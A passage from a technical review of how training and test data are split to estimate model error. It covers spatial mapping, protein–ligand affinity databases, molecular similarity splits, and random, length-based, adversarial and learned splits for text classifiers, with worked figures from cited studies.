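4. Divide by the average distance between all pairs of training points.

In their example, the nearest training point is 2.46 away and the average distance is 2.29, so the index is 2.46 / 2.29 = 1.07. To set a limit, they calculate each training point's index using only points in other folds, and take the value that 95% of training points do not exceed. Places with an index above this limit are outside the area.

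They tested the limit on 972 simulated mapping tasks in Europe, using an outcome on a scale from 0 to 1. The true error differed from the cross-validated error by only 0.002 on average inside the area, but it was considerably higher outside it.

The area depends on the split. Under a random split of clustered plots, each test plot has a very similar training plot, so the limit is low and the area is small. The low error from a random split can therefore be correct if researchers apply it only to that area. But the index cannot detect a change in how features relate to biomass. For example, two forests with the same climate may look alike from a satellite and still hold different amounts of wood.

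### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

In *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling*, Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026) repeated the Amazon simulation with four layouts of training plots: random, missing from some areas, clustered, and confined to one region while the map covered another. The distance-matched folds gave reliable error estimates for the first three layouts. For the fourth, both the matched folds and the spatial blocks understated the error, because no division of plots within one region can reproduce prediction in a different region. Limiting the assessment to the area of applicability brought the estimates closer to the true error.

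Two of these three researchers had helped to develop distance matching, but Brenning and Suesse (2026) tested it independently in *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction*. They used simulated maps in which the variance of the noise rose fourfold from west to east. Distance matching removed the bias when the 200 measured places were clustered, but not when they were concentrated towards one end of the map. In that case, the error also depended on local conditions, which distance does not capture.

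Their own method, target-weighted cross-validation, deletes neighbours at varying radii to create both easy and hard tests. It then weights the errors so that the tests match the map in local conditions as well as distance. The resulting error estimate was nearly unbiased for all three layouts they tried.

They also applied it to nitrogen dioxide, an air pollutant, at 503 monitoring stations in Germany. The weighted error estimates were typically 15% to 35% lower than those from other methods, including the random split. Half the stations are in the most densely populated 2% of the country, where pollution is harder to predict. The variance of a linear model's errors was three times as high in urban areas as in rural ones.

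As a rough example, suppose the mean squared error is 3 in the densest 2% of the country and 1 elsewhere, with half the stations in each area. The average is 2 at the stations but 0.02 × 3 + 0.98 × 1, or 1.04, over the whole map. After taking square roots, the map's typical error is 28% lower than the error at the stations. A random split can therefore overstate the map's error if the measured places are harder to predict than the rest of the map.

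The true error of the German map is unknown, so this case cannot confirm that the weighted estimate is right. The estimate is also imprecise, because the weights reduce the 503 stations to an effective sample of 63.

Many comparisons still report only a random split and a split by block. In *A comparison between geostatistical and machine learning models for spatio-temporal prediction* (2025), the error of a fine-particle pollution model rose from 0.41 with a random split to 0.53 with a block split. Which figure is closer to the map's true error depends on how far the unmeasured places are from the sensors.

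### Neighbouring frames of drone video

Video frames have the same problem in time as well as space. *Beyond the Performance Illusion* (Patil, Jain and Krishnan, 2026) examines 10,209 images from 288 drone videos of 14 cities, used to train software that detects objects such as pedestrians. Consecutive frames show almost the same scene, so under a random split a detector can do well partly by memorising the background.

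Their alternative keeps together all frames of a video, as well as videos that a pretrained network identifies as looking alike. This reduced the number of test images with a near-duplicate in the training set by 98.5%. Part of that reduction is built into the method, because it separates images by the same kind of similarity score that the team used to count duplicates.

Keeping each video together is clearly right for a detector that will analyse new flights. Keeping similar-looking videos together may go too far, for the reason Wadoux and colleagues gave. Some new flights will pass over streets that resemble those in the training data, so a test without such streets overstates the average error. For a drone that will patrol the same streets again, later flights over those streets would be a better test than either split.

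## Drug molecules and proteins: test items similar to training items

Databases of proteins and drug molecules seldom label related items, so anyone who wants a grouped split has to infer the groups from how similar the items are. By contrast, a video's file name or a forest plot's coordinates show which records belong together.

Most drugs work by attaching to a protein. Binding affinity is how strongly a small molecule, called the ligand, attaches to a particular protein. Chemists often give it as a pK value, the negative base-10 logarithm of a concentration, such as the one at which half of the protein molecules have a ligand attached. Each extra unit of pK means a tenfold lower concentration is enough. Accurate predictions of affinity would let drug companies screen candidates by computer and make only the most promising ones.

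These databases contain many similar proteins because evolution produces new proteins by modifying old ones, so proteins with a recent common ancestor have similar chains of amino acids. Biologists measure this similarity with sequence identity, the percentage of positions at which two chains have the same amino acid after a program lines them up. The databases also contain many similar molecules because when chemists find a molecule that binds, they make many variants of it, often with the same scaffold (the molecule's rings and the chains that connect them, without the side groups).

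The Tanimoto similarity of two molecules is the number of small fragments they share divided by the number of distinct fragments in the two together. If one molecule has 40 fragments, the other has 50 and they share 30, the similarity is 30 / (40 + 50 − 30), or 0.5. For one protein in a drug-screening benchmark, *Data Leakage and Redundancy in the LIT-PCBA Benchmark* (2025) reports 323 pairs of active molecules, one in the training set and the other in the validation set, with a similarity of at least 0.6. Many of these pairs had a similarity above 0.9.

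### PDBbind and its usual test set

Graber, Stockinger and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction*, examined PDBbind, a database of 19,443 protein–ligand complexes with known structures and measured affinities. Developers usually train on PDBbind and test on a benchmark called CASF, whose 2016 version has 285 complexes. They remove the test complexes from the training data but leave in similar complexes.

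Graber and colleagues compared every test complex with every training complex. They treated a pair as too similar if it met three conditions:

- The proteins had a TM score, which compares three-dimensional shapes on a scale from 0 to 1, above 0.8.
- T + (1 − d) was above 0.8, where T is the Tanimoto similarity of the ligands and d measures how far apart their atoms lie once a program has superimposed the proteins. Ligands with a T of 0.6 therefore had to lie closer together than ligands with a T of 1.
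- The affinities differed by no more than 1 pK unit.

Nearly 600 pairs met all three conditions, and they involved 49% of the test complexes.

The team made a cleaned training set, CleanSplit, by removing the training complex from each such pair. They also removed any training complex whose ligand was almost identical to a test ligand (T above 0.9) and whose affinity was within 1 unit. This took out 711 complexes, or 4%. Nearly half of the training complexes also closely resembled others in the training set, so the team thinned out the most similar clusters, which removed another 1,451.

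They retrained a published neural network, Pafnucy, and their own network, GEMS, on both versions of the data. For comparison, they also tried two simple lookups. One predicts the average affinity of the five most similar training complexes, and the other averages the five with the most similar ligands, regardless of protein. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) in pK units on the 285 test complexes. The R² values are approximate, calculated by assuming that always guessing the average gives an error of about 2.2.

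| Method | Error, full PDBbind | Error, CleanSplit | R², full PDBbind | R², CleanSplit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pafnucy | 1.046 | 1.484 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| GEMS | 1.223 | 1.308 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Lookup, similar complexes | 1.517 | 1.648 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Lookup, similar ligands | 1.539 | 1.711 | 0.50 | 0.38 |

With the full data, Pafnucy had the lowest error of any published model that the team found for the whole benchmark, typically a factor of 11 in concentration (10^1.046). After the cleaning, its typical error rose to a factor of 30, about the same as the error from looking up relatives in the uncleaned data. The error of GenScore, another published network, rose much less, to a factor of 23 (10^1.362).

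The smaller training set probably did not cause these losses. Cleaning removed only 12% of the complexes, and in GEMS, thinning out the clusters lowered the test error.

GEMS also did surprisingly well without any information about the protein, even though affinity depends on both partners. Trained on the full data with ligands alone, it had an error of 1.424. General features of ligands may explain some of this result, but GEMS could also copy the affinities of similar ligands in the training data. On the cleaned data, its error was 1.572 with ligands alone and 1.308 with the protein included. Some predictive ability therefore remained after the cleaning, and in GEMS part of it came from the protein information. The comparison with the other networks favours GEMS somewhat, because the team redesigned it after poor early results on the cleaned data but ran Pafnucy and GenScore as published.

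Graber and colleagues also identified 144 test complexes that had no similar training complex before the cleaning. GEMS had an error of 1.483 on these complexes when trained on the full data and 1.367 when trained on CleanSplit. Together with the overall errors, these figures imply that the error rose from about 0.9 to 1.2 on the other 141 complexes, which did have similar training complexes before the cleaning.

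The filter has a weakness, however, because it uses the test answers. Suppose a test complex has a pK of 6 and three close relatives with values of 5.8, 6.3 and 8.5. The filter deletes the first two and keeps the third, so a predictor that copies relatives is now wrong by 2.5. Graber and colleagues kept relatives like the third because they show how a small change in structure can greatly alter affinity. But the cleaned test may be harder than a test on complexes with no relatives at all. The contrast between the 141 and the 144 complexes is probably too large for the same reason, since the 144 seem to include complexes whose relatives have different affinities.

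*Leak Proof PDBBind* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier cleaned version of the database that limits the similarity of proteins and ligands without considering affinity. Developers cannot safely mix the two versions. According to *HonestAffinity* (2026), only 161 of the 285 CASF complexes lie outside the earlier version's training set, so the other 124 are in the training data of any model that uses it.

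### Building a split from similarities

Most similarity-based splits follow the same steps:

1. Compute the similarity of every pair of items. PDBbind has 189 million pairs.
2. Link all pairs whose similarity is above a threshold.
3. Gather linked items into clusters.
4. Assign each whole cluster to training or test.
5. Discard items that still bridge the two sides.

The third step can fail because of chaining. If molecule A resembles B, and B resembles C, all three end up in one cluster even if A and C have little in common. In a dense dataset, such chains can link nearly every item, leaving almost no separate clusters to divide between training and test sets. Some tools therefore cut large clusters where the similarity is weakest, which creates the bridging items in step 5.

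Each record in affinity data pairs a drug with a protein, so a record can also link the training and test sides by having one partner in each. Suppose a researcher assigns a fifth of the drugs and a fifth of the proteins to the test side, and the records pair drugs with proteins at random. Then 64% of records have both partners in training, 4% have both in test, and 32% have one in each. The researcher must discard that 32% to ensure that neither partner in a test record appears in training.

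Joeres, Blumenthal and Kalinina (2025), in *Data splitting to avoid information leakage with DataSAIL*, take a different approach that needs no threshold. Their tool, DataSAIL, looks for the division with the lowest total similarity between the sides:

L = sum of sim(x, x′) over all pairs x, x′ on different sides

The DataSAIL paper proves that finding the best split is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large dataset. DataSAIL therefore groups the items into a fixed number of clusters and uses standard optimisation software to assign each cluster to a part of the split. In the paper's test on toxicity data, about 50 clusters were enough for a good split.

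*ReLaG* (2026) and *Refnd* (2026), by Lavertu, Côté and colleagues, describe two tools that do use a threshold. Both tools save time by searching for each item's likely neighbours instead of comparing all pairs.

| | DataSAIL | ReLaG | Refnd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Lowest total similarity between the sides | No relatives across the split, apart from chance resemblances | No links across the split |
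| Threshold | None | Matched to unlabelled data from the intended use | Set by the user |
| Discards | Drug–protein records that straddle the split | Nothing | Training items still linked to a test item (optional) |

Total similarity can be low even when a test item has a close relative in the training set. Suppose one test molecule has a similarity of 0.95 to one training molecule and 0.1 to 999 others, for a total of about 101. A second test molecule has a similarity of 0.15 to all 1,000 training molecules, for a total of 150. The second molecule counts as the worse leak because its total is higher, even though only the first has a near-copy in training whose answer a predictor can copy.

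### ReLaG's simulation and Refnd's peptides

To find out which split predicts performance in use, Lavertu and colleagues simulated peptides, which are short chains of amino acids. Each dataset had 15,000 peptides in 1,000 families, and each family came from repeatedly mutating a random ancestor. They labeled each peptide using a fixed formula based on properties such as electric charge, plus a little noise. They made a second dataset the same way from new families to represent real use, and repeated the whole simulation 100 times.

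With a random split, the correlation between predictions and labels was 0.86 on the test set but 0.74 in simulated use. In that split, 98.4% of the test peptides were within the chosen distance of a training peptide. With the ReLaG split, only 1.9% were, and the test correlation differed from the correlation in simulated use by 0.005 on average.

The simulated use contained only new families, so the simulation supports a grouped split only for users who will encounter new families. Users predicting for new members of the training families would do better than 0.74. The artificial peptides also fit ReLaG's assumptions exactly, since every peptide belongs to one family and the families are independent.

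DataSAIL left 46.5% of test peptides with a close relative in training, yet its test correlation was within 0.004 of the correlation in simulated use. The share of test items with a relative is therefore a poor measure of how inflated a score is. Perhaps DataSAIL left fewer or more distant relatives in training than a random split did, but Lavertu and colleagues did not test this.

They tested Refnd on 11,059 real peptides. The task was to predict how well each peptide stops the growth of the bacterium *E. coli*. Refnd and MMseqs2 both used a limit of 50% sequence identity. MMseqs2 is a widely used clustering program whose shortcuts cause it to miss some similar pairs. The training sets were the same size for all three splits. The table shows the correlation between predictions and measurements, averaged over ten repetitions.

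| Predictor | Random split | MMseqs2 clusters | Refnd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.599 | 0.553 | 0.516 |
| Small neural network | 0.664 | 0.575 | 0.505 |

As with the knee-injury data, the more flexible predictor lost more. Lavertu and colleagues also divided one random test set by how close each peptide was to the training data. The network's correlation was 0.729 for the 1,494 peptides with a training relative at 80% identity or more, and 0.498 for the 231 with none above 50%. (The paper's conclusion gives 0.77 and 0.42, which do not match its results table.)

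The 0.498 is close to the 0.505 under Refnd, even though the network behind the 0.498 was trained on randomly chosen peptides. This suggests that the lack of relatives, rather than some other effect of Refnd's procedure, caused most of the fall. The comparison is only rough, because a correlation based on 231 peptides has an uncertainty of about ±0.1.

Because Refnd is strict, it also discards a fifth of the dataset, leaving an average of about 8,870 peptides in the three parts of its split combined. Lavertu and colleagues consider Refnd's scores the most realistic among the three splitting methods, but they had no peptides from actual use to check this.

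### The choice of threshold

The similarity threshold determines which items count as relatives, and therefore which task the test represents. If only near-copies count, more distant relatives remain in both the training and test sets. The cleaned database of Li and colleagues, for example, allows a ligand similarity of up to 0.99 between its parts, so it relies mainly on separating the proteins. If even slight resemblances count, the test contains only items unlike anything in training. Joeres and colleagues warn that this gives "overly pessimistic results" when the items met in real use will resemble the training data.

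When only some of the molecules in real use have close relatives in the training set, a random split can underestimate the error, and a split that removes all relatives can overestimate it. The same problem can arise with partly clustered forest plots.

For Refnd, Lavertu and colleagues recommend the same principle as distance matching for maps: set the threshold so that test items lie about as far from the training data as items from the intended use do. ReLaG automates the choice:

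1. Pool the training data with unlabelled items from the intended use, and form clusters at many different thresholds.
2. At each threshold, measure the distances from the training clusters to one another, and from the clusters of new items to the training clusters.
3. Find the largest gap between the cumulative curves of these two sets of distances. A gap of 0 means that the sets match, and a gap of 1 means that they do not overlap.
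4. Use the threshold with the smallest gap.

For images of handwritten digits, which have no families, the procedure gave a threshold of zero, which makes the method an ordinary random split. For the antimicrobial peptides, it gave a distance threshold of 0.55, which corresponds to 45% sequence identity.

No threshold worked for BELKA, a drug-screening competition in which the smallest gap was 0.98. Every training molecule contained a triazine ring, which was absent from one part of the test set. A later analysis found that none of about 2,000 teams beat random guessing on that part. No split of the training data could have measured this new-population error, as with forest plots confined to one region.

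A researcher who does not know how the model will be used cannot set the distance between training and test items to match that use. *AI-Driven De Novo Binder Design*, a review of methods for designing proteins that bind to a target, recommends reporting results under progressively stricter splits. Readers can then look for the result closest to their own use.

### Are scaffold splits too easy or too hard?

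Many benchmarks for small molecules use a scaffold split, which keeps all molecules with the same scaffold on the same side of the split. It is quick to compute, but two molecules that differ by a single atom in a ring have different scaffolds, so near-copies can still end up on both sides. Molecules with little in common can also have the same simple scaffold, which keeps them together. *KinDEL* (2024), which presents a dataset of molecules tested against two proteins, rejects the scaffold split for both reasons. Its molecules have about 300,000 different scaffolds, many of which occur only once, and the most common is a plain benzene ring.

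*A Systematic Survey and Benchmark of Deep Learning for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) cites a comparison on 60 datasets, each from a different cancer cell line. Scaffold splits gave much higher scores than splits that kept clusters of similar molecules together. The survey also cites the chemist Walters, who objects that the clustering method captures only part of the similarity between molecules, and that the clusters vary so much in size that the scores may become noisier.

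DataSAIL's measure also suggests that some scaffold splits do a poor job of keeping similar molecules in the same set. If its scaled score is the share of all pairwise similarity that crosses the split, a random split into 80%, 10% and 10% should score about 1 − (0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1²), or 0.34. In *Addendum* (2026), Joeres, Blumenthal and Kalinina report 0.331 and 0.337 for the recommended scaffold splits of two popular datasets, one on HIV and one on whether molecules pass from the blood into the brain. DataSAIL's own splits scored lower, at 0.307 and 0.287. These figures do not show that the scaffold splits had no benefit, because keeping a few very similar molecules together may barely change a total over all pairs.

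The effect on measured error differs widely between properties. In *When Three-Dimensional Conformer Ensembles Improve Molecular Property Prediction Beyond Two-Dimensional Fingerprints* (2026), replacing a random split with a scaffold split raised the error by 38% for water solubility and by 83% for the energy released when a molecule dissolves. For lipophilicity, the tendency to dissolve in fat instead of water, the error rose by only 4%. In *Feature Space Selection and Heterogeneous Effect Estimation for Blood-Brain Barrier Permeability* (2026), the AUC of a random forest fell only from 0.972 to 0.959, averaged over 200 scaffold splits.

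A small drop may mean that the model learned something that holds across scaffolds. This is plausible for lipophilicity, which depends largely on small groups of atoms that occur in many molecules. The drop may also be small because the split left molecules in the training data that closely resemble test molecules. Measuring each test molecule's similarity to its nearest training molecule would help distinguish these explanations.

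*Beyond Scaffold Splits* (2026) proposes a harder test. It ranks groups of molecules by their distance from the typical scaffold and from their ten nearest neighbours, and puts the most unusual fifth in the test set. This measures how well a model predicts for unusual molecules, which is a different task from predicting for new but ordinary ones. *De Novo Structure Prediction from Tandem Mass Spectra*, a review of methods for identifying molecules, likewise distinguishes maximising the shift between training and test data from minimising leakage.

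The main argument against stricter splits is that drug projects often work on molecules similar to known ones. Once chemists have a promising molecule, they spend much of their effort on variants of it, and the training data will include earlier variants when they need a prediction for the next one. The survey cites work by Sheridan, who found that estimates were too pessimistic when the split made training and test molecules less similar, and most realistic when models were trained on earlier molecules and tested on later ones.

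A team refining a known molecule should train its model on the earlier variants of that molecule and test it on the later ones. A team looking for an entirely new starting point needs test molecules that have no close relatives in the training set. Most public benchmarks don't allow the first kind of test because they don't record when chemists made or measured each molecule.

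## Text classifiers: splits by sentence length and splits chosen to be hard

A split that separates similar molecules makes a test harder by removing close relatives of the test molecules from the training data. Researchers who work with text have gone further, some by testing classifiers only on the longest sentences and others by searching for the division of the data on which a classifier does worst. A lower score from such a split is a better estimate only if it is closer to the score on newly collected text.

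In *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020) tested several data splits on seven language tasks. For each task, they compared the scores from different splits of a main dataset with the score on a new sample from similar sources, such as another news agency or a later year. A length split put roughly the longest tenth of the sentences in the test set, so every test sentence was longer than any in training. For an adversarial split, they made the test set as different from the training set as they could.

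The models varied with the task. A neural network labelled each word in a sentence with its part of speech, such as noun or verb. BERT, an early pretrained language model, turned sentences into lists of numbers. A logistic regression used these numbers to predict which word from a list appeared in a sentence, or whether two neighbouring words had switched places. Other networks wrote headlines, rated translations, predicted emojis in tweets and sorted news headlines by genre.

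Raw scores are hard to compare across different samples, so the team reported error reduction:

r = (score of model − score of baseline) / (1 − score of baseline)

The baseline is a random guesser or, for headline writing, a program that copies the article's first sentence. If guessing is right 50% of the time and a classifier is right 90% of the time, the classifier removes 0.4 / 0.5, or 80%, of the baseline's error.

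### Making the test set different from the training set

The adversarial split relies on the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that points in one set must move to coincide with those in another. Moving points at 1, 3 and 5 onto 2, 4 and 6 takes an average of 1 unit, while moving points at 1, 2 and 3 onto 4, 5 and 6 takes an average of 3. The measure W for forest maps is a distance of this kind, but the mapmakers wanted it to be small.

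Finding the worst split is NP-hard, like finding DataSAIL's best one, so Søgaard and colleagues used an approximation:

1. Represent each sentence by its features, and index the sentences by their Wasserstein distances so that near neighbours are quick to find.
2. Pick a sentence at random as a centre.
3. Put its nearest neighbours in the test set, and train on the rest.
4. Repeat with other centres, and average the results over five runs.

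Each run removes one neighbourhood from the training data. The resulting split is difficult but probably not the worst possible, because the centre is random.

### Results on newly collected text

The table shows error reductions, except for translation quality, where the figures are typical errors and lower is better.

| Task | Random split | Length split | Adversarial split | New sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
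| Parts of speech | 0.962 | 0.960 | 0.944 | 0.927 |
| Which word a sentence contains | 0.527 | 0.232 | 0.250 | 0.279 |
| Swapped words | 0.808 | 0.695 | 0.706 | 0.450 |
| Headline writing | 0.095 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.069 |
| Translation quality (error) | 0.626 | 0.621 | 0.711 | 0.767 |
| Emojis | 0.125 | 0.196 | −0.040 | 0.091 |
| News genre | 0.681 | 0.720 | 0.634 | 0.618 |

The random split underestimated the error on new samples in all seven tasks. The gap was largest for swapped words, where the BERT classifier cut the baseline's error by about 80% under the random split and 45% on new samples. If the baseline is right half the time, those reductions correspond to accuracies of about 90% and 72%.

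Even splits designed to be hard often gave better scores than new text did. This happened with the length split on five tasks and with the adversarial split on four, so an adversarial score is not a safe lower limit for performance on new text. On those four tasks, the random split also gave better scores than new text did.

The adversarial split still predicted the new-sample score better overall, coming closer than the random split on five of the seven tasks. The length split came closer on only four, and for parts of speech the difference was tiny. For emojis and news genres, the length split gave higher scores than the random split, perhaps because longer texts contain more clues. Scores also depended on the rule used to choose the test set. For swapped words, the error reduction was 0.731 when the test sentences contained rare words and 0.798 when they were of randomly chosen lengths.

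Hard splits can understate the error partly because they only rearrange texts already in the dataset. Søgaard and colleagues trained headline-writing models on articles from different periods and tested them on articles from 2004. On a score for matching pairs of words, the model trained on 1999–2003 beat the copying baseline by 0.098, while the one trained on 1994–1998 beat it by only 0.051. Part of the difference came from headlines increasingly using "US" instead of "U.S.", a change that no split of the older articles could fully reproduce.

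The new samples may also come from a somewhat different population. For parts of speech, the team checked this with a simple classifier, like the partition classifier for X-rays. It distinguished the new sample from the original data with 69% accuracy, compared with 64% for two sections of the original data, a small difference. The team reported no such check for the two BERT tasks, whose new samples came from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly older books. A difference in writing style could account for part of the fall from 80% to 45%.

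### Random and adversarial new data

Liu and Dorr (2024), in *The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability*, used data from 19 languages to test the advice to use adversarial splits. Their models divided words into meaningful parts, such as "avocado" and "s" in "avocados". For each language, they set aside 10% to 50% of the words as new data, chosen either randomly or adversarially. They split the remaining words both ways and compared the resulting scores with those on the new data. The scores are F1, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of a model's detections that are right with the share of true cases it finds.

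When the new words were a random sample, the random split predicted the score almost exactly. The best model scored 0.80 on both the test set and the new words. Under the adversarial split, it scored 0.76 on the test set and 0.79 on the new words. When the new words were an adversarial sample, the random split overestimated scores by an average of 0.15 across four models, and the adversarial split by 0.09.

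These results follow largely from how Liu and Dorr chose the new words, since a random test set resembles another random sample from the same list. All the new words came from the original datasets, as Liu and Dorr acknowledge, so the experiment cannot show which kind of sample real new text resembles. It does confirm that an adversarial split can underestimate error when the new data are also unusual.

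### Learning to split

An adversarial split of this kind looks only at the features. Bao and Barzilay (2022), in *Learning to Split for Automatic Bias Detection*, also used the labels and a classifier's mistakes to find a split on which the classifier fails. Their method trains two neural networks, a splitter and a predictor:

1. The splitter reads each example with its label and outputs the probability of placing it in the training set. At first, it divides the examples at random.
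2. The predictor learns from scratch on the training set and then classifies the test set.
3. The splitter changes its probabilities so that test examples the predictor got right tend to move into training, and those it got wrong tend to stay in the test set.
4. The two networks repeat these steps until the gap between training and test performance stops growing, usually within 50 rounds.

Without further constraints, the splitter could succeed trivially by leaving almost no training data, or by putting every positive example in training and every negative one in the test set. Bao and Barzilay therefore had it minimise a sum of three terms:

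total loss = L_gap + Ω₁ + Ω₂

L_gap is small when the splitter puts correctly classified examples in the training set and misclassified ones in the test set. Ω₁ grows as the share of examples in the training set moves away from 75%. Ω₂ grows as the mix of labels in either set moves away from the mix in the whole dataset.

MNLI is a dataset of sentence pairs in which the task is to decide whether one sentence implies the other, contradicts it or does neither. On 206,175 of these pairs, a classifier based on BERT was 79.4% accurate under a random split and 27.8% accurate under the learned split, which is worse than guessing among three equally common classes. Most pairs with negation words such as "never" were contradictions in the learned split's training set but not in its test set, so a classifier that relied on those words gave wrong answers.

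The method also found known biases in other kinds of data. In one set of bird photographs, 95% of the waterbirds in the official training data had water behind them, and the splitter strengthened the link between waterbirds and water backgrounds in its own training set. In a collection of toxicity tests, the splitter put 58% of the compounds active in one test into training, but only 17% of those also active in a second test, although it had no access to the second test's results.

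### A large gap can come from the split alone

Hard splits exist even for data with no bias to discover. Suppose a dataset has 400 examples, half labelled "yes" and half "no", and one yes-or-no feature unrelated to the label, so each of the four combinations of feature and label has 100 examples. A splitter can put all 200 examples whose feature matches the label in the training set, plus 100 of the 200 that don't match, 50 with each label. The other 100 form the test set.

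This split satisfies both of Bao and Barzilay's constraints, since 75% of the examples are in training and each set is half "yes". In training, the feature matches the label two-thirds of the time, so a classifier learns to copy it. In the test set, the feature never matches the label, so the classifier's accuracy is zero. Under a random split, accuracy would be about 50%, which correctly shows that the feature is useless.

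Wrong labels can make even a perfect classifier score badly. Bao and Barzilay deliberately mislabelled some images of handwritten digits, and when 20% of the labels were wrong, the splitter put more than 99% of the mislabelled images in the test set. If the test set holds a quarter of the data, about 80% of its labels are wrong, and a classifier that identifies every digit correctly scores about 20%.

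A split can also remove something that a learner needs. Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019), in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*, use a dataset of eight short logic sentences that can illustrate this. Each has the form "if A then B". A is true or false, and B is a truth value, either as it stands or with "not" in front of it. In logic, such a sentence is false only when A is true and B is false. Two of the eight sentences produce each row of this table:

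| A | B | "If A then B" | Copy B, ignore A |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | True | True |
| True | False | False | False |
| False | True | True | True |
| False | False | True | False |

If a split puts both sentences from the last row in the test set, the six training sentences fit "if A then B" and "copy B" equally well. The two rules give opposite answers on the test sentences, and a learner cannot tell from the training data which rule is right. A learner that prefers the simpler rule, "copy B", gets both test sentences wrong. If only one sentence is held out at a time, the other sentence from its row stays in training, and a suitable learner can get all eight right.

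Geiger and colleagues call a split fair if a simple baseline learner, given the structure of each sentence and the correct value of every part, can learn the task perfectly from the training data. They built much larger sets of sentence pairs that met this condition. Standard neural networks still failed on these sets, while networks designed for the task did well but not perfectly. A large gap on a fair split is evidence of a weakness in the predictor, because at least one learner can learn the task from the same training data.

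Outside knowledge can sometimes replace the missing examples. Anyone who knows what "if" means in logic would answer the two test sentences correctly. *What Language Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes classifiers trained on deliberately skewed data and tested on ordinary data. In predicting income, AUC was 0.809 with representative training data and 0.414 with skewed data. Adding prior knowledge drawn from a language model raised the skewed-data AUC to 0.745. On a heart-failure dataset, the same method recovered only 7% of the loss. The income dataset is public and widely used, so the language model's training data may have included information about it.

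### Uses of hard splits

A hard split is most useful for finding weaknesses that researchers can then check by other means. In *Latent Feature-based Data Splits to Improve Generalisation Evaluation*, Züfle, Dankers and Titov (2023) looked for blind spots in hate-speech detectors. They trained a language model to detect hate speech, grouped the posts by the model's internal representations, and held out the most isolated group and its neighbours, keeping the mix of labels the same. On Reddit comments, the F1 score for hate speech was about 0.82 under a random split and mostly between 0 and 0.25 under the hard split.

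Züfle and colleagues had also set aside a random 10% of a second dataset before making the splits. On this sample, models trained on the hard split did about as well as models trained on a random split. The hard split had therefore left enough data to learn the task in general, and the models failed only on the held-out posts. In one case the researchers examined, these posts lay between the regions of normal and hateful posts, so they may have been unusually ambiguous. Züfle and colleagues expect such splits to understate performance in real use, and recommend them for research, not for estimating that performance.

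Learned splits can also improve a classifier. Bao and Barzilay grouped examples by label and by the side of the split they fell on, then trained a new classifier to minimise its loss on whichever group it handled worst. They tested it on groups defined by the known biases, such as waterbirds photographed on land, but did not use those biases in training.

| Task | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, learned splits | Average, ordinary training | Average, learned splits |
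|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds or landbirds | 64.8% | 86.1% | 90.7% | 91.2% |
| Blond hair or not | 41.1% | 83.3% | 95.8% | 87.2% |
| Relation between two sentences | 60.4% | 72.1% | 81.9% | 78.7% |

The gains for the worst groups are evidence that the splits revealed real problems, although average accuracy fell on two tasks. The method cannot find a bias if the data contain no exceptions to it. If every polar bear in a dataset stands on snow and every white dog on grass, no split can separate the animal from the background.

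Søgaard and colleagues prefer to estimate error on several independent test sets, and recommend hard splits only when those are unavailable. *ReasonSTL* (2026) combines these approaches in a benchmark for translating written requirements into formal logic. The benchmark has a random split, a split that holds out whole scenarios, and about 200 test requirements that people wrote without the templates used to generate the rest.

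### Unfamiliar combinations, difficulty levels and longer tasks

Researchers now use hard splits to test whether language models can combine familiar steps in new ways. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained small models to apply sequences of operations to strings of letters, such as sorting the letters and then keeping only the vowels. The test sequences were absent from training, but some gave the same results as a training sequence. For example, sorting a string and then finding its most common letter gives the same answer as doing those steps in reverse order.

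Models trained only on final answers were 70% accurate when every test sequence had an equivalent in training, and 4% accurate when none did. Two sequences counted as equivalent if their outputs matched on at least 1% of inputs. As with similar molecules, the result depends on this definition. When the threshold was 95%, accuracy was 84% even when no test sequence had an equivalent in training by that standard, because many partial equivalents remained there.

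In another experiment, the operations were random letter substitutions, so no two sequences were equivalent. Models trained only on final answers got every unseen sequence wrong. Models that also learned the intermediate results were almost perfect, so the tests were solvable, at least for a model with that extra information.

Pruthi and colleagues also trained Llama 3-8B, a larger pretrained model, to predict the output of computer programs. Its accuracy rose substantially when the training data included other programs that performed the same function as the test programs, but only slightly when it did not. The programs also differed in several ways the team could not control, so the lack of equivalent programs in the training data may not be the only cause of the smaller gain.

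A split by difficulty needs a measure of what is hard for a model. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, estimated this from the results of thousands of language models on six benchmarks, using a formula from educational testing:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

Here θ is a model's ability and β is a question's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and one whose ability is 1 unit higher has a 73% chance. Kordi and colleagues divided each benchmark into ten levels of difficulty, trained models on one level and tested them on the others. The benefit of training generally shrank as the gap between the training and test levels grew, and some models scored worse than they had without the extra training. This happened whether models trained on easier or harder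 questions than they were tested on, so a good score on hard questions does not guarantee a good score on easy ones.

Length was an unreliable sign of difficulty. Questions with longer answers tended to be harder for models on one mathematics benchmark (a correlation of 0.56) but slightly easier on a broad knowledge benchmark (−0.28). This may help explain why Søgaard and colleagues did not consistently get a harder test by splitting on sentence length.

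The software around a model also affects whether longer tasks are hard. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) used short tasks for training and tasks 2 to 64 times longer for testing. One version of the system gave the model the whole text. In the other, the text stayed outside the model, which wrote code to divide it and send short pieces to further copies of the model. The model on its own often did better on the short training tasks but improved less on the long ones. In the second version, performance on long tasks closely followed performance on short ones, because each copy still handled a short, familiar piece. Some of the long texts exceeded the model's normal length limit, and the team had to extend that limit to test the model on its own, which may have worsened its results.

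## Malware and malicious-prompt detectors: splits by date and by source

New text differs from old text mainly because topics and styles change. Malware also changes because its authors want to escape detection, so next year's malicious programs will differ from the ones in a detector's training data.

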